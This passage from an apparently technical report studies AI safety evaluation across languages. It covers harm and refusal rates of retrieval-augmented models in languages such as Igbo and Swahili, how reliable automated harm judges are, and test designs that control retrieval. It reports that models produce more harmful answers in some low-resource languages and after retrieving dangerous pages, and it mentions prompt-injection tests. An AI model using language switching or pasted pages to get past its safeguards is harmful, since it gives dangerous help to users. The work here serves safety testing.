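| Open, 3–14B | Igbo | 8.9% | 19.3% | 69.6% | 2.2% |
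| Open, 3–14B | Swahili | 25.0% | 16.9% | 54.7% | 3.5% |
| Closed-weight | Chinese | 76.6% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| Closed-weight | Hindi | 77.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Closed-weight | Igbo | 81.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Closed-weight | Swahili | 90.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

For the small open models in Igbo and Swahili together, 17.9% of the harmless answers were refusals and 79.2% were deflections or failures. Some of the failures were generic remarks on the topic, which may have been indirect refusals. If generic answers don't count as failures, the 79.2% falls to 62.5%.

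The small models' harm rate in these two languages was 59.1%, so 40.9% of their answers were harmless. If 17.9% of those were refusals, the models refused only about 7% of the time. Counting every harmless answer as a refusal would overestimate the refusal rate almost sixfold.

Refusal was the largest category of harmless answers in every language for the closed-weight models and for the two larger open models combined (70.4% to 79.0%). But of those two open models, Qwen-3.5-27B refused in more than 90% of its harmless answers in each language, compared with 17% to 46% for Gemma-4-31B. In the audit, 41% to 61% of Gemma's harmless answers counted as harm-like. Gemma's percentages come from only 17 to 22 answers per language because it gave few harmless ones, but they show that a group average can be a poor guide to one model.

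Nawal and colleagues also estimated what share of all answers fell into each category when the request was in another language and the page stayed in English. "Low-resource" is the average for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Request language | Harmful | Refusal | Failure | Harm-like |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open, 3–14B | English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Open, 3–14B | Low-resource | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
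| Open, 27–31B | English | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Open, 27–31B | Low-resource | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Closed-weight | English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Closed-weight | Low-resource | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The small models' harm rate was 11.6 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, but the models did not refuse more often. Instead, the rate of failed answers rose by 13.8 points. Excluding those answers, the harm rate would be about 70% in English and 68% in the low-resource languages, so nearly all of the apparent safety gain would disappear. In the closed-weight models, refusals fell by 15.5 points and harm rose by 14.2.

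Even the larger models often failed in Igbo. Failures made up 27.8% of the closed-weight models' harmless answers to Igbo requests, compared with 5.5% in English. For the two larger open models, the figures were 39.0% in Igbo and 11.8% in English.

A model that doesn't fetch the page hasn't necessarily refused. When the closed-weight models didn't fetch the page in Lao and Haitian Creole, all their non-empty answers were refusals, as were about 97% of those from the two larger open models. For the small models, the share was 65.5% in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. The rest were mostly misunderstandings, failed answers or statements that the model couldn't read the language.

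### How reliable the audit is

No one has checked the audit's labels by hand, and the instructions may have influenced them. The prompt asked GPT-5.4-mini why the response "remained safe" and included the original harm score, which probably discouraged it from finding harm that GPT-4o had missed. In the audit of translated requests, GPT-5.4-mini could also see which model had written each answer, but this made little difference. When the researchers withheld the model's name, 94.6% of the labels stayed the same, compared with 96.4% when they repeated the original audit on a sample.

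Nawal and colleagues also ran the audit on answers that GPT-4o had scored as harmful. GPT-5.4-mini labelled 34.4% to 65.6% of them at least partly harmful, depending on the language, compared with less than 8% of the harmless answers. The researchers treat this as evidence that the audit can distinguish failed answers from harmful ones. But GPT-5.4-mini didn't label a third to two-thirds of GPT-4o's "harmful" answers even partly harmful, so the two models seem to have applied different standards.

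The audit has no label for information refusals. This matters less here because every page helps with the request, but a model that reads Igbo badly might still reply that the answer isn't on the page, and GPT-5.4-mini could have counted that reply as a safety refusal. An audit of a live search, which often returns irrelevant pages, would need a separate label for information refusals.

### Errors by the harm judge

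The audit starts from GPT-4o's division of the answers into harmful and harmless, which may be wrong. To check it, one native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi scored 400 answers on the same five-point scale. Their scores matched GPT-4o's exactly for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.72 and 0.75 in all three languages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

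GPT-4o therefore seems to be about equally accurate in these three languages. Each language had only one annotator, however, so the rate of agreement between native speakers is unknown. No native speaker checked the harm scores in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, where errors are most likely.

For those four languages, Nawal and colleagues used two indirect checks. They translated a sample of answers into English with NLLB, an open translation model, and had GPT-4o score them again. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro score a separate set of answers in the original language.

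| Answer language | Harmful, original text | Harmful, English translation | Same label after translation | GPT-4o and Gemini agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Igbo | 46.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% | 80.1% |
| Swahili | 51.4% | 58.8% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Lao | 49.3% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 72.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.7% | 51.3% | 94.7% | 84.9% |

After translation, the labels on 31 of the 163 Igbo answers changed from harmless to harmful, and 14 changed the other way. GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in the Igbo text, or the translation software may have turned broken Igbo into clear English, which made useless answers look useful.

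Translation errors probably account for part of the change. When the researchers used Microsoft's translator on some of the same kinds of Igbo answers, GPT-4o gave the two English versions the same label only 72.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 translated the closed-weight models' answers in the required languages, at least 94.7% of the labels stayed the same in every language, including Igbo. This may be because those models write clearer Igbo or because GPT-4.1 translates it better.

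The 10.5-point increase in Igbo can't explain most of the small models' 12.8-point drop in harm between English and Igbo requests, though it is nearly as large. The small models answered up to 73% of the Igbo requests in English, and those answers needed no translation.

Gemini labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o in all four languages, and most disagreements were over answers that only GPT-4o labelled harmful. The translation check suggests that GPT-4o labels too few Igbo answers harmful, but the comparison with Gemini suggests that it labels too many. Many of the changes after translation involved borderline answers. If only scores of four and five had counted as harmful, at least 89.9% of the Igbo and Swahili labels would have stayed the same after translation.

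### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have compared automated judges with native speakers in more languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested a single model in a pilot exercise in November 2024. Its next exercise, announced in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), was about language. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

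The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, without retrieval. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and human annotators checked its labels. The annotators disagreed with 18.9% of the model's labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed with at most 5%.

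The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) highlights the gaps in Japanese and Telugu. A shortage of text can't fully explain them, because Japanese has far more text online than Swahili. The Cantonese and Farsi tests also left out prompt-injection tests, which try to override a model's instructions and caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them. Cantonese might have had a much higher rate with the full set of tests.

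The judge and the annotators disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted and the annotators did not. The judge's errors in recognising refusals varied by language. In Farsi, models often explained the problem before declining, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. In Swahili, it labelled an answer that began with "Sorry, I can't" as "no refusal", yet overall it counted significantly more refusals than the annotators did. A single correction for all languages would therefore make some of the refusal rates less accurate.

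A judge can also be more reliable for one kind of label than another. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but they disagreed on about 8% of the refusal labels outside the prompt-injection tests.

Some answers were too confused to fit either label. When asked in Telugu whether a certain man was someone's parent, a model produced incoherent Telugu and then an English passage about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The institutes added an "N.A." label for such cases during the exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for made-up, off-topic, garbled and mixed-language answers.

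An answer can also pass because the model misunderstood the request. In one French test, the model had instructions not to discuss space travel, and the user asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model decoded it wrongly as a question about the world's largest country. Its answer passed the test because it didn't mention space travel.

The Cantonese results show that a model may not answer in the language being tested. One model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. Scoring these answers correctly would be little evidence that a judge can read Cantonese.

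The human labels weren't always reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed significantly, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer. Farsi had only one annotator. Some of the differences in the judge's apparent accuracy may therefore come from the annotators.

### Checks in other languages

Researchers don't always check their LLM judges against human judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that didn't. It also reviews a 2024 comparison in which people and models agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better (average kappa of 0.49) but less well when they rated each answer separately (0.31). Agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. The comparison wasn't specifically about safety, but most safety judges also rate one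 answer at a time.

Some researchers avoid judging each language separately. Chua and colleagues compared their automated labels with those of six experts on 50 Singlish texts and found a kappa of about 0.7 for each of the three models they chose. They then reused the Singlish labels for the Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations. Reusing labels works for a fixed set of texts if the translations are as harmful as the originals, but not for a model's answers, because the model writes a different answer in each language.

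The choice of judge can also change the measured refusal rate. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two automated refusal detectors in ten African languages. The project's own detector found more refusals in those languages than the standard one, possibly because it could read longer answers without cutting them off. Both detectors found more refusals of unsafe requests in English than in the African languages. Human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of the labels from the project's automated judge.

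*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares two judges and includes a check by native speakers. Its main judge, Gemma-4-31B, labelled each answer as refusal, compliance or unusable. It counted any answer with no substantive help as a refusal, so the refusal label could include information refusals and language deflections. Gemma and a second judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed closely in every language, with kappas from 0.86 to 0.90.

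Native speakers then reviewed 320 of Gemma's labels in each Indian language. Their agreement with Gemma was similarly high in most languages, but in Telugu the kappa was only 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the problem may be limited to a few kinds of request. Even so, two judges from different companies agreed with each other on Telugu answers much more closely than a native speaker agreed with Gemma. Nawal and colleagues checked their automated harm labels in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole only against other automated labels, so they could miss errors that the models share.

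## How to hold retrieval language and sources fixed in a test

Even with a perfect judge, harm rates in Swahili and English are comparable only if the model had equivalent documents in both tests. Evaluators can arrange this in several ways, each of which controls some parts of the system and lets others vary, so the choice depends on what they want to measure.

### Six designs

| Design | Held fixed | Free to vary |
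|---|---|---|
| Live search with logging | The system and the test dates | Source availability, search queries, ranking, document language |
| One fixed page per request | The page | Whether the model fetches it, and the answer |
| Document replay | The documents, their order and their language | The answer |
| Parallel collection | Source availability and content | Search queries, ranking, document language |
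| Search in one language | Document language | Source availability, ranking |
| Requests answerable in every language | The existence of an answer | Quality of the sources, ranking |

Live search with logging is the easiest method to set up. The evaluator sends each request to the complete system in every language and saves the search queries, the ranked results, the text that reached the model and the answer. Alternating between languages over the same days and from the same location helps keep a change in the search engine from being mistaken for a difference between languages. Most of the work is reading the documents afterwards and labeling their relevance. Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, because web pages change.

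Nawal and colleagues gave the model one fixed page per request, so it only had to fetch that page. Finding a suitable page for each request takes work, but the test is easy to run after that. The design differs from ordinary use, because few users paste in the address of a page that helps with a crime. Every page in the study also directly helped with the request, so the harm rates are probably higher than ordinary searches would produce.

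In document replay, the evaluator stores the search results for the English request and puts the same documents in the context, in the same order, when the request is in Swahili. This takes little more work than the original search, but it tests the Swahili request only with documents that an English speaker would get. A fuller version also stores the results of the Swahili search and tests each request with each set, which gives four combinations. If harm changes with the document set, the search contributed to the gap. If it changes with the request, the cause is the model's handling of the request or a fault in the translation. Replay is harder when a model searches several times, because the software has to return stored documents for queries that nobody anticipated.

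To build a parallel collection, the evaluator translates every document into every language tested, then lets the retriever search the result. An answer that exists in English then also exists in Swahili, and the retriever still ranks documents as usual. Translation is the main cost, and it limits the size of the collection. A search can also return the same document in two languages. Amiraz and colleagues avoided this by keeping one randomly chosen version of each document.

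A filter is enough to restrict the search to one language, but the choice of language changes what the test measures. If Swahili requests are run against Swahili pages and English requests against English ones, the full gap in source availability remains. If all requests are run against English pages, the available sources are the same, though the search engine may still rank them differently for a Swahili query.

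The last design keeps only requests that have an answering document in every language. Native speakers have to look for the documents, and many requests will drop out. Of the 2,827 questions that Park and colleagues studied, 0.58% had a recorded answer page in the Arabic Wikipedia, so an English-Arabic test would keep about 16. Their method probably missed some Arabic answers, but the loss would still be large. The remaining requests would also concern unusually well-covered subjects, so their harm rate might not apply to the dropped requests.

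### BordIRLines and its search modes

Changing which languages a search covers can change a model's answers even when the question stays the same. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested this with BordIRLines, a benchmark of 720 multiple-choice questions about who owns 251 disputed territories. They asked about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, 49 languages in all. The questions are harmless, but a safety test could vary the search languages in the same way.

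The documents are paragraphs from Wikipedia. The retriever searched only the articles about the territory and its claimants, and the model received the ten highest-ranked passages. One territory is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims. A question about it in Spanish has these versions:

| Search mode | Languages searched |
|---|---|
| No search | None |
| Question language | Spanish |
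| Question language plus English | Spanish, English |
| All relevant languages | Spanish, Arabic, English |
| English only | English |
| Swapped | Arabic |

Li and colleagues measured consistency as the share of language pairs in which the model named the same country. If a model names Spain in English and Spanish but Morocco in Arabic, one of the three language pairs agrees, so its consistency is 33%.

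Compared with no search, searching only in the question's language raised consistency by 8.8 points for Command-R, a model trained for retrieval, but lowered it by 5.8 points for GPT-4o and 5.7 for GPT-4o-mini. Searching all relevant languages raised Command-R's consistency by 17.2 points. The researchers attribute this kind of improvement to the range of perspectives the model receives. Sharing the same pages probably also matters, because the English-only mode had the least varied sources and the highest consistency overall.

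Their measure of geopolitical bias is the percentage by which the model names the country that controls a territory more often in that country's language than in the other claimants' languages. Searching all relevant languages reduced this bias to 2.4% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

In the swapped mode, the bias became negative for some models, reaching −9.0% for a Llama 3 model. With a rival claimant's pages in its context, the model was less likely to name the controlling country when asked in that country's own language. Wikipedia articles about the same territory evidently differ enough between languages to change answers. If a safety test retrieves separate pages for each language, the language gap it measures will include the effect of these differences.

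#### What reached the model

The same search setting can return a very different mix of passage languages depending on the language of the question. When the search covered all relevant languages, 93.9% of the passages for English questions were in English, while 54.7% of those for Korean questions were in Korean. Lao and Armenian questions returned passages only in their own language, while Haitian Creole and Nepali questions returned mostly passages in other languages. Evaluators therefore need to record the language of every passage as well as the search setting.

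The retrieved passages also varied in relevance. GPT-4o judged only 21.5% of them relevant, under a strict definition that required direct discussion of the territory's status. When Li and colleagues tested relevant and irrelevant passages separately, they could use only 446 of the 720 questions, because filtering left the rest with no passages. Requiring a relevant passage in every language would probably have removed many more questions.

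GPT-4o's relevance labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 76%), but the annotators covered only five of the 49 languages. Agreement on which country a passage supported was low. A safety test that labels pages as helping with or opposing a request could have similar trouble with subtle texts.

#### Citations

In another experiment, GPT-4o had to cite the passages it used. Li and colleagues report overall citation rates only for the mode that searched all relevant languages, so those rates don't show how citations changed between modes. For English questions, 94.8% of the citations were to English passages, almost exactly their share of the context. For Korean questions, 28.5% were to Korean passages, about half their share of the context. For Traditional Chinese questions, 44.9% were to Traditional Chinese passages, which made up 34.1% of the context.

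In low-resource languages, the share of citations to passages in the question's language ranged from 0% to 100%, compared with roughly 20% to 60% in high-resource languages. Li and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages are prone to large swings in preference. However, ten of the 49 languages, including Haitian Creole, have only one question each, and Lao has three. One answer can set the rate for a whole language, so much of the spread may be due to chance.

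Asking for citations also changed some answers. Given passages in the question's language, GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands to Vietnam when asked in English or Malay, but to China when it had to cite its sources. A language comparison therefore needs the same answer format throughout.

The Spratly questions also show that a model can give different answers even when it retrieves the same source. In the English-only mode, the retriever found the same neutral passage for the question in every language. GPT-4o still answered "Vietnam" to the Vietnamese question and "China" to the Simplified Chinese one, and its explanations presented the evidence to fit each answer. The other nine passages may have differed between languages, so they could have caused the different answers. Replaying an identical full set of documents would have ruled this out.

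Li and colleagues gave the instructions in English and had the model write its explanations in English, so BordIRLines can't measure the effect of answering in another language. A safety test has to vary the answer language separately.

### A test plan for English and Swahili

A test of one language pair can combine document replay with a smaller live search. The plan below uses 300 harmful requests, 150 written by English speakers and 150 by Swahili speakers. Each request is then translated into the other language, and a native speaker corrects the translation. If all the requests started in English, the test would also be comparing translations with originals.

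Every harmful request also needs a harmless one on the same subject. For example, testers could pair a request for instructions on building a roadside bomb with a question about when armies first used such devices. The same document should contain both answers. If the model answers the harmless question in English but not in Swahili, it probably has trouble with Swahili, and a low harm rate in that language is then weak evidence of safety.

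#### The documents

Each request comes with three sets of documents, based on the conditions in RAG-Safety-Bench:

- The oracle set has one document that answers both the harmful and the harmless question, plus two on-topic documents that answer neither.
- The on-topic set replaces the oracle document with a third on-topic document.
- The random set has three harmless documents on unrelated subjects.

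All three sets contain the same number of documents, and the evaluator should keep document lengths similar across them. The sets require four documents on the subject of each request, or 1,200 in total, plus a shared pool of random ones. Some of the documents should be originally written in Swahili, for the same reason that some of the requests are.

Machine translation of dangerous documents can fail in ways that ordinary translation doesn't. Some of the pages that Nawal and colleagues translated triggered the provider's safety blocks, so they had to use a different model for those. Their software also checked for empty or refused output, repeated text, abrupt endings and output that was too short, and it retried any faulty page in smaller pieces.

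For each translated oracle document, a native speaker should compare the passage that contains the answer with the original. Ki and colleagues translated web pages into eight languages with Google Translate and report an average score of 0.541 on COMET, an automatic estimate of translation quality. They describe that score as reasonable, but an average doesn't show whether the sentence with the answer was translated correctly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recorded the answer passage for every question in their benchmark, which would make the check much faster. The translated documents should stay under restricted access, because some will be the first Swahili version of dangerous instructions.

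#### The controlled runs

The evaluator varies the request language, document language and answer language separately. Two options for each give eight combinations, and testing each combination with the three document sets gives 24 cells. For example, one cell has a Swahili request, an English oracle set and a Swahili answer.

The model receives the documents as the results of a completed search, so the instruction about the answer language can't affect whether it searches, whereas it could in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues. All cells use the same system prompt, which allows the model to use its own knowledge as well as the documents. Without that permission, the random set would mostly produce information refusals.

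The model also receives the same requests without documents, and in a comprehension test it summarises each request in one English sentence. In the table, each request counts as one model call in each cell of the controlled part.

| Part of the test | Cells | Requests per cell | Model calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests with documents | 24 | 300 | 7,200 |
| Harmless requests with documents | 24 | 300 | 7,200 |
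| Both kinds without documents | 8 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Comprehension test | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Controlled total | 60 | | 18,000 |
| Live search, both kinds | 4 | 300 | 1,200 to 2,400 |

The whole test takes roughly 19,200 to 20,400 model calls for each model tested. The total varies because each live search request takes one call if the model answers directly and at least two if it searches. The upper figure assumes one search per request, so repeated searches would increase it.

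A team with less money could keep only the harmful requests with documents and always ask for an answer in the request's language. This smaller design has 12 cells and 3,600 calls, but it can't separate the effects of request language and answer language. Dropping the harmless requests and the comprehension test would also make low harm rates in Swahili much harder to interpret.

The 16,800 answers outside the comprehension test and the live search need labels for harm, safety refusal, information refusal, language deflection and realisation failure. In RAG-Safety-Bench, pairwise agreement in English between three automated safety judges ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.66. Using two judges would take 33,600 further calls. Native speakers should check a sample from every cell with Swahili answers.

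If changing one language alters the harm label on 20% of the requests, 300 matched pairs measure the average difference in harm rate to within about 5 percentage points (95% interval). For the 150 requests originally written in Swahili, the margin is about 7 points. Very safe models need a larger test. A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 requests could still have a true harm rate of about 1%, so the test could not distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.8%.

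#### The live runs

In the live part, the complete system receives the harmful and harmless requests in both languages and searches as it would for a user. The software records whether the model searched, the text and language of each query, and the top 50 results. For each result, it also records its language, its rank and whether its text reached the model.

Annotators then label each document the model received as containing the answer, on topic or unrelated. These labels match the three document sets in the controlled runs. If each request leads to one search and five documents, annotators have up to 6,000 request-document pairs to label.

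When no answering document reaches the model, a tester can check the log of the top 50 results to see whether the retriever found one but ranked it too low. If the top 50 contains none, there may be no such document, or the retriever may have missed it. Searching again with other retrievers and with queries in both languages would help settle this, though it can't prove that none exists.

### Objections to controlled tests

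Translating one page into every language helps isolate the effect of language, but the result is a poor estimate of what users experience. Swahili speakers don't find translated English pages when they search. They may find a local news report, a forum post or nothing at all. In the swapped mode of BordIRLines, original pages in different languages had different effects on the answers, and translating a single page removes those effects. Including some Swahili originals helps only partly, because their English translations are equally artificial.

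Holding the documents fixed also removes the retriever from the test, and the retriever may be the least safe part of the system or the part that keeps harm low. Indira Saravanan and Fraser acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test the retriever, and that a complete evaluation would need to cover how ranking, rewritten queries and the model's own safety interact. A parallel collection restores the ranking step, but it is much smaller and tidier than the web.

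The hardest objection to answer is that translated tests miss local forms of harm. A list of translated English requests won't include a rumour about a Kenyan county election or an insult that exists only in Swahili. Better translation checks wouldn't add these cases, and Nawal and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't establish cultural equivalence.

Writing half the requests in Swahili first would bring in some local harms, but the comparison can include only those that make sense in English. An insult with no English equivalent, for example, has no English harm rate to compare with. Evaluators can still test such requests but should report them separately.

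### Why both kinds of test are needed

Controlled and live tests can't replace each other, because a controlled test measures how the model behaves when given particular documents, while a live test measures how often users get harmful answers from the current system. The live result includes the effects of missing pages and poor rankings.

Suppose the live test finds less harm in Swahili than in English, while the controlled test finds no difference. The model itself is then probably no safer in Swahili, and the lower rate comes from the search. The harm rate could rise as soon as someone publishes more Swahili pages or the company improves its retriever. A company that tested only the live system would not know about this risk.

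Conversely, a controlled test might find that the model is much more harmful in Swahili when it has a document that answers the harmful request, while the live test finds few harmful answers because such documents almost never reach the model. The controlled test has then found a weakness that few users currently encounter, but someone could still exploit it by pasting a dangerous English page into the chat.

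An evaluator can combine the results of the live and controlled parts because both use the same document labels. The live logs show how often the model gets an answering, on-topic or unrelated document in each language, and the controlled runs show how it responds to each type. If the harm rate predicted from these results isn't close to the live rate, the controlled test is missing something important, such as several searches in a row or documents that contradict each other.

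### Harmful requests with a multilingual retriever

The most direct test would send harmful requests in several languages through a working retriever while controlling which sources exist in each language. Five of the closest studies each have some of these features.

| Study | Harmful requests | Languages | Retriever ranks documents | Source availability controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nawal and colleagues | Yes | Seven | No | Yes |
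| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Yes | English | No | Yes |
| An and colleagues | Yes | English | Yes | No |
| Amiraz and colleagues | No | Arabic, English | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | 49 | Yes | Only the languages searched |

None of the five papers covers harmful requests, languages, retrieval and sources together. Nawal and colleagues come closest on harmful requests and languages, and Amiraz and colleagues come closest on retrieval and sources, so a direct test could combine their methods.

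An evaluator could take the 1,200 documents from the English-Swahili plan and add a much larger set of harmless pages, so the retriever has something to rank them against. As in the study by Amiraz and colleagues, every document would exist in both languages, and the evaluator would randomly choose which version to put in the collection. The evaluator would send the same 300 harmful requests through the retriever in both languages, then repeat the test with a new random selection to check that the result doesn't depend on which documents were in Swahili.

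## How to divide a language gap among its causes

Controlled runs produce a harm rate for each combination of request language and documents. The evaluator still has to work out how much of a language gap comes from the model and how much from the search. There is usually more than one valid way to divide the gap, and the answers can differ a lot.

### Tool calls and harmful answers

Harmful yield, the admission rate (AR) times the post-admission harm rate (HR) when every called answer has a score, can rise because of either rate. Between English and another language $\ell$, the yield $Y$ changes by

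$$Y_\ell - Y_{en} = (AR_\ell - AR_{en})\,\frac{HR_{en}+HR_\ell}{2} + (HR_\ell - HR_{en})\,\frac{AR_{en}+AR_\ell}{2}.$$

The first term is the part due to admission, and the second is the part due to harm after a call. The two terms add up to the whole change. This is the two-factor case of a method for comparing population rates described in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau.

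The table applies the formula to two models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Every called answer in these four conditions has a score.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, English to Igbo | Qwen-2.5-3B, English to Haitian Creole |
|---|---:|---:|
| AR | 21.3% to 77.4% | 72.3% to 94.9% |
| HR | 44.4% to 79.9% | 76.6% to 49.1% |
| Harmful yield | 9.5% to 61.8% | 55.4% to 46.6% |
| Part due to admission | +34.9 points | +14.2 points |
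| Part due to harm after a call | +17.5 points | −23.0 points |
| Total change | +52.4 points | −8.8 points |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, AR rose by 56.1 points. Multiplying that by the average HR of 62.15% gives 34.9 points of the total increase. HR rose by 35.5 points, and multiplying that by the average AR of 49.35% gives the other 17.5 points. About two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from extra calls.

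That share depends on using averages. If AR rises first, with HR still at its English level, the extra calls add 24.9 points and the later rise in HR adds 27.5. If HR rises first, it adds 7.6 points and AR adds 44.8. Each part's contribution differs by 19.9 points between the two orders. This difference is the product of the two changes, so it appears whenever both rates change. The formula gives half of this interaction to each part. The Census Bureau considers the lack of a separate interaction term an advantage because it makes the results easier to interpret. Here, though, the interaction is more than a third of the total increase, so evaluators should report it as well.

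Qwen-2.5-3B looks safer in Haitian Creole because its yield fell by 8.8 points. But it called the tool more often, so the fall comes entirely from less harm after a call. In the comprehension test, it understood 30.1% of the Haitian Creole requests, compared with 99.7% in English. Among the harmless answers that the four small open models gave to Haitian Creole requests, 54.2% were realisation failures and 42.1% were refusals, compared with 23.8% and 70.1% in English. Much of the 23-point reduction in harm after a call is probably due to misunderstanding, but the formula can't show how much. Measuring that share would require labels for the reasons behind this model's harmless answers.

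### Different requests in each language

HR counts only requests with a call, so a change in AR can alter HR even if the model treats each request the same way. A real change in how the model treats requests can also leave the rates unchanged.

For the four closed-weight models, harm was 21.0 points higher in Haitian Creole than in English on requests where a model called the tool in both languages. The pooled HR was nearly the same, at 45.2% in English and 45.3% in Haitian Creole.

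The published counts show how both results can be true. The models called the tool in 462 cases in English and 936 in Haitian Creole, where a case is one model with one request. In 441 of the 936, the model had also called the tool in English, and 66.0% of those cases led to harmful answers. Only about 27% of the other 495 did. In Haitian Creole, the models seem to have called the tool for many more requests that they usually declined after reading the page, which brought the average rate of harmful answers after a tool call back down to its English level.

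The model gave 215 more harmful answers in Haitian Creole than in English. Of this increase, 133 came from new cases and 82 from cases in which the model had already called the tool in English, so more than a third came from greater harm on the same requests. Applied to the pooled rates, the yield formula instead attributes almost all of the 18-point rise in yield to extra calls.

Nawal and colleagues used two subsets to deal with this problem. The matched subset contains cases with a call and a usable harm label in both languages. The English-admitted subset contains every case with a call in English, paired with the same case in the other language. The table shows the results for the closed-weight models.

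| Request language | Change in HR, all calls | Change in harm, matched cases (95% interval) | Harm, English-admitted cases (45.2% in English) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese | +22.7 | +22.2 (17.4 to 27.1) | 73.5% |
| Hindi | +18.7 | +19.4 (14.3 to 24.6) | 69.9% |
| Igbo | +29.2 | +39.1 (33.6 to 44.7) | 83.9% |
| Swahili | +20.6 | +29.0 (23.8 to 34.2) | 77.8% |
| Lao | +8.5 | +25.1 (19.7 to 30.5) | 73.0% |
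| Haitian Creole | −1.6 | +21.0 (16.0 to 26.2) | 66.0% |

The column for all calls weights the four models equally, so its Haitian Creole figure differs slightly from the pooled one. Matching makes little difference in Chinese and Hindi, where AR rose by about 5 points. It makes the most difference in Lao and Haitian Creole, where AR rose by about 37 and 40 points.

In the two larger open models, harm on matched cases rose in every language, by 2.2 to 16.8 points, though the smallest rise, in Haitian Creole, wasn't statistically significant. Harm fell in every language in the four small open models, and the falls in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole were significant. In the English-admitted subset, harm also rose in the larger models, from 56.6% to between 62.4% and 76.4%, and fell in the small ones, from 68.9% to between 52.5% and 67.4%.

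The English-admitted subset only partly removes the problem, because a model that called the tool in English may not call it in the other language. Only 389 of the closed-weight models' 462 English cases had a scored answer in Chinese. The 73 missing cases mostly had harmless answers in English, so losing them makes the increase look larger (28.3 points, compared with 22.2 in the matched subset).

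Matched cases are comparable with each other, but they aren't typical of all requests. Copyright requests make up 27% of the 296 requests, but more than half of those for which the closed-weight models called the tool in English. Without copyright requests, and counting only requests that the models had understood, harm still rose from 47.8% to 67.1% in the four low-resource languages.

Statisticians call a group such as "cases called in both languages" a principal stratum. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) warns that splitting an effect by principal strata doesn't give the same result as splitting it into direct and indirect effects. The 21.0 points for Haitian Creole therefore can't replace the change in HR in the yield formula, which covers all requests. To measure the effect of language on all requests, an evaluator has to supply the documents every time, even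 when the model wouldn't have searched.

### The model and the documents

Once the evaluator controls which documents the model receives, a similar calculation can separate the model's contribution to the gap from the search's. Let $H(q,d)$ be the harm rate when the model receives a request in language $q$ with the documents that the search found for the same request in language $d$. The rates in this table are invented.

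| | Documents found for the English version | Documents found for the version in language L |
|---|---:|---:|
| Request in English | 20% | 9% |
| Request in language L | 31% | 12% |

The model is less safe in L with either set of documents. The L request leads to 11 points more harm than the English one with the English search results, and 3 points more with the L search results. A live test would show only the 20% for English and the 12% for L, so the system would look 8 points safer in L. It would look safer only because the L search finds documents that lead to less harm.

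There are two ways to get from 20% to 12%:

$$
\begin{aligned}
H(L,L)-H(en,en) &= [H(L,en)-H(en,en)] + [H(L,L)-H(L,en)] = 11 - 19 \\
&= [H(L,L)-H(en,L)] + [H(en,L)-H(en,en)] = 3 - 11.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line changes the request before the documents, and the second reverses the order. Both add up to −8, but the sizes of the model and search effects differ between them.

#### Why the two orders differ

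The effect of the request language depends on the documents. Suppose 60% of English searches and 10% of L searches find a document with the answer. When the search finds one, the model's harm rate is 28.8% for English requests and 46.2% for L requests. Otherwise, the rates are 6.8% and 8.2%. These numbers reproduce all four rates in the table.

Switching to L therefore adds 17.4 points of harm when the documents contain the answer and 1.4 points when they don't. The English search results contain the answer 60% of the time, so with those results the switch adds 11 points on average. The L results contain it 10% of the time, so with those the switch adds an average of 3 points.

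Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Asking in L adds 3 points to the harm rate with the documents that L speakers get today, and would add 11 points if the L search returned the same documents as the English one. A company planning to add English pages to its L search would need the 11-point figure, along with the 31% harm rate it might then face.

#### Direct and indirect effects

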